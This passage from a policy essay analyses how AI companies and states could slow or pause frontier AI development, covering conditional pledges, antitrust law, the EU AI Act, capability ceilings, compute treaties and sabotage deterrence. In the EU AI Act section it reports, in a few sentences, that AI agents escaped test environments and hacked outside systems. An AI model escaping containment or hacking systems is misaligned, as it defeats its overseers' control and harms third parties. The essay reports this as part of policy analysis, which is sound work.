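The claim about staff is less clear. People who joined a company to build powerful AI might leave if it stopped, and competitors would be glad to hire them. But racing also drives people away. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Amodei says that responsible practices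 attract many of Anthropic's best recruits. If he is right, a company might keep more of its staff during a pause than his opponents usually assume, at least while it can still pay them. No departures over the November delay have become public, but the delay hardly tests the claim, because most researchers still had plenty of work on new capabilities.

An AI company's influence depends partly on money. A company that stops training can still sell its existing models, and Anthropic was profitable in 2026, according to Karpf. But once rivals released clearly better models, customers would switch, and the company would have less to spend on safety research and less influence in discussions about regulation. A short pause would avoid most of these losses.

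Supporters of stopping hope that the sacrifice would alarm governments. The closest precedent came in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Withholding the model probably made Anthropic's warning more credible, since the company was giving up sales. But the governments were also reacting to what the model could do, and it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

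The November announcement had no such effect in its first days. No government is known to have adopted a measure because of it, and the warning that American agencies issued on 2 December was about cryptography. One likely reason is that Anthropic offered no new evidence of danger. It said that no incident had prompted the delay, so officials who weren't already worried learned little to change their minds. A complete stop would be much harder to ignore, but governments would still ask why the company had stopped, and they might suspect a financial or technical problem if it couldn't show them its reasons.

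As for norms, Anthropic wants other AI companies to delay too, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. None had publicly matched the delay by early December. OpenAI proposed common limits on capability, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but it did so on the same day as Amodei's essay, so the proposal can't simply be a reply to the essay. It may be too soon to expect other companies to match the delay, since even a cooperative follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model races until it has caught up.

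Weaker developers often use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the strongest company releases nothing new, they have nothing new to copy. Anthropic's pause on general releases may therefore slow them more than its pretraining delay does, provided nobody steals the unreleased models. The pause does much less to slow a rival that makes its own discoveries. Four months after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra.

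The AI Futures Project thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, partly as a signal to China. But Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. On that view, a company that stopped alone could not gain enough time, and its main reason to stop would be to persuade others to act. To persuade them, it would need to publish the evidence that had frightened it and let outsiders confirm that it had stopped. Anthropic published such evidence with Mythos, and its embedded evaluators might make outside confirmation possible, but no company has yet done both while halting its research.

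## Which rules could bind competing companies in one country?

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, but it would keep its place if a rule slowed them equally. In Gan's baseline, a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe nearly four times as much as one lab's restraint. But many rules for AI companies limit something other than speed, or carry such small penalties that a company in a close race might ignore them.

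### The White House accord

The weakest instrument is a voluntary promise, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip designer Nvidia, and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026).

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

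1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

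The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but stressed that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company could still get into legal trouble indirectly. If Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, falsely told investors that it had carried out the audits, they could sue over the false statement rather than the missing audits.

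Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). This is a serious weakness in the third layer, because an auditor who checks only whether a company's controls work as designed could approve weak controls. Common standards would help, and there has been some progress towards them. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

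The fourth layer could also help. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who heard such warnings themselves might have acted on them. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a company still gains as much by moving first.

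### Promises that depend on other promises

Crowdfunding often works like the conditional pledge that physicists proposed in 1939, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose five companies are each considering a six-month pause. A company that pauses loses $3 billion in profits. But its pause makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth $1 billion to each of the five companies, including itself.

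| Companies that pause | Result for each company that pauses | Result for each company that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | −$2 billion | +$1 billion |
| 2 | −$1 billion | +$2 billion |
| 3 | $0 | +$3 billion |
| 4 | +$1 billion | +$4 billion |
| 5 | +$2 billion | – |

Whatever the others do, each company is $2 billion better off carrying on than pausing, so without a pledge nobody pauses. Suppose the companies can sign a pledge that takes effect only if all five sign. A company that signs loses nothing if another refuses, and it gains $2 billion if all five sign and keep their word.

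If four signatures were enough, the four companies that signed would gain $1 billion each and the fifth would gain $4 billion, so each company would hope to be the one that didn't sign. Requiring all five to sign removes this temptation but lets any one company block the pause.

The pledge makes it safe to go first, but companies could still cheat. Once all five have promised to pause, a company that secretly carries on gets $4 billion instead of $2 billion. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, only a penalty of more than $4 billion would deter it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the penalty has to be more than $20 billion.

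AI companies have come close to making such a pledge. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

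In June 2026, as Felstead reports, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or stop for a while if the other leading developers did the same and it could check that they had. This is a prediction rather than a promise, and it does not specify which developers count as leading. Anthropic noted that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to settle disputes.

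### A pause that starts with a failed test

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a trigger for AI developers to pause work together. Under their scheme, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and notifies the other developers. All of the developers then stop developing and deploying similar models, restrict access to similar ones already in use, and publish no related research. Work resumes once the developers have understood the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

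The scheme has four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, and the only cost of refusing is public criticism.
- **A collective agreement.** Developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions. If the agreement is a binding contract, a developer that breaks it may have to pay damages.
- **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells everyone when one fails. They have agreed to pause if that happens.
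- **A legal duty.** The law requires both the tests and the pause, and a regulator can punish developers that refuse.

Companies would have less reason to avoid finding dangers under a shared pause than under the safety frameworks they write for themselves. A company that has promised to stop alone if it finds a danger has a reason not to look very hard, because its competitors will carry on. If they have to stop too, the company loses much less by finding one. However, a developer too far behind to have a similar model could keep working and catch up. The companies would also start racing again after each pause, so the reward for moving first would return.

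Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest definitions for later work. They don't say how dangerous a model has to be to fail, or how similar another model has to be before its developer must stop. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but people with very different thresholds for "sufficiently" could agree with that statement.

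OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows why the definition of a failed test matters. OpenAI could not rule out that its next model had critical hacking abilities. If a rule had counted that uncertainty as a failed test, Anthropic and Google would also have had to stop work on similar models. If the rule had required a test to prove the danger, no company would have had to stop, including OpenAI.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

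In the United States, the second and third versions might be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main competition law, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains how a court would probably approach a pause.

A court applying antitrust law to a pause in development would first look for an agreement between the companies. If each company decided to pause on its own, even under the same public pressure, there would be no agreement and little legal concern. If there was an agreement, the court would have to decide how strictly to treat it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a pause looks very much like one because competitors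 would be promising not to develop or release products.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who don't deal with the companies. This seems reasonable, but few company lawyers would want to rely on it. A company that lost might have to pay three times the damage it caused, and customers and state governments could sue even if the federal government had no objection.

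Felstead considers the shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement because each company signs only with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

Encouragement from the White House would not be enough to protect the AI companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up prices, although they argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved it. The AI companies would need a firmer legal basis, and several are possible.

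The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, could issue guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, the same year Anthropic asked for guidance on AI safety. In 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could describe a pause that the agencies would judge by the rule of reason. Such guidelines would reassure companies but wouldn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

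Congress could also create an antitrust exemption. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests modelling one on existing laws that protect information sharing and joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face actual rather than triple damages. But that law generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, so an agreement to pause would need a new provision.

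The Defense Production Act allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow research would be a much bolder step, because the law exists mainly to ensure that the country has the supplies it needs.

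A law requiring the pause would be the cleanest solution, as Felstead says, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. He saw no sign in June that such a law was coming. AI companies could lawfully campaign for one together, although they might not be allowed to agree privately on the same limit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that competitors don't break the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for legislation, even if it would restrict competition.

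### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a tiny sum for companies of this size.

The European Union's AI Act has much stronger penalties and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

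Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Basu reported that in September OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, more than 900 times that fine. A company that expected to win the race by breaking the rules might pay the fine. Losing European customers would probably deter it more.

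The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also suggests that a model may fall outside the rules if a company uses it only for internal work that isn't essential to its products. This could be a large gap, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that in October the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. It also reported that some lawyers think the research exemption excludes such tests from the law. The Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December, which Reuters summarised.

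The Act therefore makes rushing an unsafe product onto the European market less rewarding, but it does little to slow competitive development inside laboratories.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei wants American law to reach inside the laboratories. In June he called for compulsory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay goes further. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

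- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
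- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The proposed speed limit is a waiting period, which Amodei recommends setting at 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), although Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. The rule would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest. If companies produced a significantly better model every six months, a 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most a third. If AI had shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could triple it. The actual delay would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model.

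The limit would be hard to define. A company could split one large improvement into several small ones, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. Anthropic's waiting period allows safety and security research, and a sensible law would probably do the same. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful for building its successor. Evaluators inside the company could catch the more obvious abuses, though they would often have to rely on judgement.

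Since every company would have to wait, none would lose its place by waiting. But the first to build a better model would still be the first to use it, so the waiting period slows the growth of a lead without removing the reward for having one. The fifth principle could do more, because if companies couldn't pass a level of capability until they had good enough safeguards, they would get ahead by solving the safety problems first.

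Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Parekh, but Trump has resisted new safety rules and could veto any such bill. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### A ceiling on capability

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to his fifth principle. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such an agreement among the companies themselves would face the same competition-law problem as a joint pause.

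A limit on capability needs a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. If the words that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the next four words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. A model that assigned equal probability to four possible words each time would get the same score. Better models have lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The ceiling on capability would therefore be set as a minimum perplexity.

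Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that usually improves smoothly as companies train larger models on more text, so a regulator might see a limit approaching. But on 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also published Anthropic's figures for the measure and offered to collaborate.

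Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model with good tools and plenty of time to reason can solve problems that it couldn't solve with a quick answer, even though it is no better at predicting text. He also argued that the measure is easy to game. Under a ceiling, companies would want their models to look weak, which is much easier than faking the abilities they want to show on an ordinary benchmark. For instance, a company could train its model without the kind of text that the regulator uses for the test.

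His third objection is probably the most serious. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could keep improving its models this way, so the rule would not slow the race.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections don't depend on his trustworthiness, and they are good reasons not to use perplexity alone. A regulator could combine it with tests of what models can do and limits on computing power. Computing power is harder to disguise because it requires large data centres, but better training methods gradually let companies achieve more with the same amount.

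### Do such rules protect the leading companies?

Many critics suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. Karpf points out that Amodei called for slower progress when Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

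There are good reasons for this suspicion. A large company can easily afford auditors and evaluators, but a small one may not. Some rules would also favour companies that don't release their models for download. Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires developers to restrict access to models already in use, which is impossible once people have downloaded them, so participants couldn't publish their frontier models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year about open-source AI and chip sales to China. Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips.

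Amodei's framework would exempt companies well behind the frontier, which partly answers the objection that regulation protects the leading companies. He also opposes using federal law to block stricter state laws, and thinks companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He writes that the law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly supports. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Even with the exemption, though, a new competitor would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

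The effect on competition also depends on the type of limit. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If both have to wait 60 days before using a new model, the leader may stay six months ahead. But if both have to stop at the same level of capability for six months, the second company can catch up. A leader that only wanted to protect its lead would therefore have little reason to want a capability ceiling, although the ceiling would stop a newcomer from overtaking the companies that had reached it.

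The objection is a strong argument against letting companies write the rules or choose their own auditors, but a much weaker one against having rules at all. Karpf doesn't use it to oppose rules. He thinks a race between a few unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

### Competitors abroad

Even a perfect American law would leave the companies with foreign competitors. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A law could stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other, but both companies and the government enforcing the limit would still worry about a Chinese company taking the lead. In Gan's baseline, a common rule that can delay the companies by at most 12 months still leaves a 47 per cent risk of catastrophe.

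Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, partly to allow a slower pace at home. Mowshowitz reports that he supports three bills for this purpose. Both think the American lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions. This is plausible for a single 60-day wait, which would use at most a third of a six-month lead. But companies would have to wait again after every significant improvement, and a ceiling might have to stay in place for years.

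Governments of large markets have some power over foreign developers. The EU can apply its rules to a Chinese model sold in Europe, and the United States could do the same for models sold to Americans. But a developer can avoid these rules by selling elsewhere or keeping its model for internal use, and if it lost control of that model, the harm might still spread to other countries. To limit what a company trains in China, the American government would have to deny it the chips or reach an agreement with the Chinese government.

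## Which arrangements could bind states?

Governments have occasionally turned one country's restrictions into a rule for all countries. They did this most successfully to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy ozone. Four years later the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.

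### From spray cans to a global treaty

The American ban on CFC sprays cost companies little, because they had other propellants and many shoppers had already stopped buying the sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, while the European Community adopted only a 30 per cent cut. World CFC production fell for several years. Then demand for refrigeration, foam and solvents grew, and by 1986 production was back near its earlier peak.

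The ban therefore gained some time. It also gave American manufacturers a reason to want a treaty, because they expected stricter rules at home and didn't want European competitors to escape them. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1986 the manufacturers supported international limits.

In September 1987 about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the effects of the treaty and of the United States alone keeping to the same limits.

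| Policy | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 | Net benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 15.7% | 50% | – |
| The United States acts alone | 10.3% | 49% | $1.4 trillion |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% | $3.6 trillion |

Either policy would cost the country about $21 billion. Acting alone would be well worth the money, mainly because it would prevent many deaths from skin cancer, but it would prevent almost none of the ozone loss by 2100.

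The Montreal Protocol was a conditional pledge that would take effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC use in 1986, had ratified it. It met that threshold in time to take effect in January 1989.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them and to refuse their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country $3 billion, and losing this trade costs it $5 billion multiplied by members' share of the world market. Staying out costs $2 billion if members make up 40 per cent of the market, so the country stays out, but $4 billion if they make up 80 per cent, so it joins. The tipping point is 60 per cent, and every new member increases the pressure on the rest. The trade limits also reduced the movement of production to non-members, since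 a factory that moved there could no longer sell to members.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. China and India, which had both held out for such help, joined in 1991 and 1992 respectively.

Every UN member has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. According to a 2022 UN assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. It is hard to tell how much the trade limits contributed to this success, because companies also developed good substitutes and only a few firms made most of the world's CFCs.

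In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported making almost none. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell.

### A club with tariffs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar use of trade against global warming in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no region joined without a tariff. Nearly every region joined when the carbon price was $25 a tonne and the tariff was a few per cent, but far fewer joined at $100 a tonne, even with a tariff of 10 per cent.

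A small tariff can benefit the countries that charge it, so the threat is believable as long as outsiders don't start a trade war in return. But the penalty also has to outweigh what a country gives up by joining, which looks much harder to achieve with AI. A government that expected advanced AI to give it power over its rivals would hardly change course over a tariff of 5 or 10 per cent. It might also finish building the AI before the tariff did much damage.

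A single country outside an AI treaty might cause the very disaster the treaty was meant to prevent, whereas a country outside the ozone treaty could do only limited harm. Cheating on an AI treaty is also harder to detect, because a secret training run doesn't release a gas that other countries can measure in the atmosphere.

AI is easier to control in one respect, because its most important input, advanced chips, comes from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A treaty could therefore let only its members buy these chips, much as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

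### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide limit on the computing power used for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out a far more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The researchers want to stop its development until that changes, possibly for decades.

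The United States and China would lead the treaty through a council that can act only if both agree. It would limit training as follows:

| Computing operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No restrictions |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

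These limits are very strict. The European Union's toughest duties begin at 10^25 operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using such models and allow exceptions for technologies such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 advanced chips into a registered data centre that inspectors can visit. In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. These chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

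Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy chips or the machines that make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without permission. They therefore think the ban is necessary, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

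The treaty's proponents concede that it would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology and create powers that a government could abuse. They answer the last objection by arguing that the current race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. This reply is fair if superintelligence is near, but much weaker if it turns out to be decades away, because governments would then have tracked researchers and chips for little benefit.

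They also acknowledge that there was no political will for the treaty in 2025, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency.

### What could inspectors check?

A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide because it is huge and uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is far below what a foreign government could detect by itself, so enforcing it would depend heavily on each country's police, sales records and whistleblowers.

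At the speed above, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in about 12 days. A training run 100 times larger would take the same chips more than three years, so inspectors would have a much better chance of stopping a very large secret project than a moderately large one.

Once inspectors had found the chips, they would still need to establish what the chips were being used for. A data centre that runs an old model can look much like one that trains a new one, just as a vaccine factory can look like a biological weapons plant. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and check some of the declared calculations by repeating them. Devices inside the chips might eventually do much of this remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist a capable government are two to five years away, and they have seen little progress since it was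 made. Until such devices exist, inspectors would need access to the buildings, which might hold commercial and military secrets.

A ban on research is even harder to enforce, because a new training method may begin as an idea in someone's head. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores such measures but warns that a government could misuse them and that publishing them might help people evade them.

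*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make its restraint believable without a treaty. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for American AI systems. But developers can't yet make models follow such rules reliably, and countries lack good ways to prove to one another what their systems will do.

### How long could a pause last?

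*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies the model of racing labs to two countries, one of them six months ahead. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gradually loses this source of progress and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses and to 27 per cent if both do, so an agreement adds little for a pause of that length. However, the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, while the two countries together could pause for 24 months and reduce the risk to 7 per cent.

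All these figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country has finished, perhaps because that country can then protect the world from the other's AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower has finished too, the 24-month joint pause still leaves a risk of 79 per cent. An agreement would then have to make the follower's development safer as well as delay it.

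Gan also works out how long both countries would keep to a joint pause. Even if neither trains a better model, both keep adding chips, so a country that cheats later will advance faster. If the trailing country cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it cheats after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, so inspectors have less time to detect cheating the longer the pause lasts.

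In the example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country starts racing too. With a probability *p* of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

This requires *p* to be at least 32 per cent. As the time available shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more closely to keep *p* that high. Eventually the burden of monitoring would exceed the 1.5 that each gains from the pause, and they would stop agreeing to bear it.

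| Assumptions | Last month in which both would agree to continue |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both also do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never agree |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | They never agree |

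The draft treaty would let its council limit how many chips the world makes each year, which should help a pause last longer. Without such a limit, monitoring would have to become much cheaper or much better over time.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. Under the arrangement, a 32 per cent chance of being caught may deter a government that weighs its interests carefully, but one that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. To bring that figure below 10 per cent, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring from the start, which is more than either would pay for in the baseline.

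A race can even be too dangerous for the agreement to work. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those of the 80 per cent scenario, a leader that caught its rival cheating in the first six months would prefer to keep waiting, because joining the race would probably be fatal. The follower would know this and cheat. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, which makes the leader's threat to join it more believable. In this scenario, both countries would keep an agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

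### Race, pause or threaten sabotage

People who want the United States to race generally believe that AI as capable as any human expert is coming soon, that it could let its owner dominate every other country, and that China is already racing for it or soon will be. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build such AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters also argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slower development might also slow their work.

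Gan's results partly support the worry about slowing down alone. If the follower races, a rule that makes American labs do their research with older models lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's. The rule slows the leader most towards the end, when the follower can catch up and its AI is very capable but less safe. The waiting period that Amodei recommends is a rule of this kind.

The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first, as a signal to China. In the plan Lifland describes, the two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown, perhaps under the draft treaty discussed above or the group's Plan A, which includes a joint pause from 2035 to 2040. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

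The pause would be a believable signal because the United States would give up part of its lead, but it would leave little time for talks. Gan's leader can wait 12 months before the follower catches up, whereas the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons took nine years to negotiate. The United States would probably have to settle for a simple, temporary agreement first.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country whose rival was close to building a dominant AI would sabotage the project, at first secretly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

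Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that deterrence through threats of sabotage would last. Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but better chips and training methods would eventually let a country manage with a smaller one. If companies protected their systems well against hackers and spies, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government that misjudged what was happening inside a data centre might start a nuclear war. Deterrence also requires much of the same information as a treaty, but has no inspectors to provide it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still leave open whether deterrence would be worse than a race, which also makes nuclear war more likely.

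A country's choice between racing and holding back appears here in four versions, each of which changes one of its beliefs. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a country.

| What the country believes | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first to build advanced AI will dominate, and the risks are moderate | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
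| A race between them is also very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate either | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation would also bring large benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

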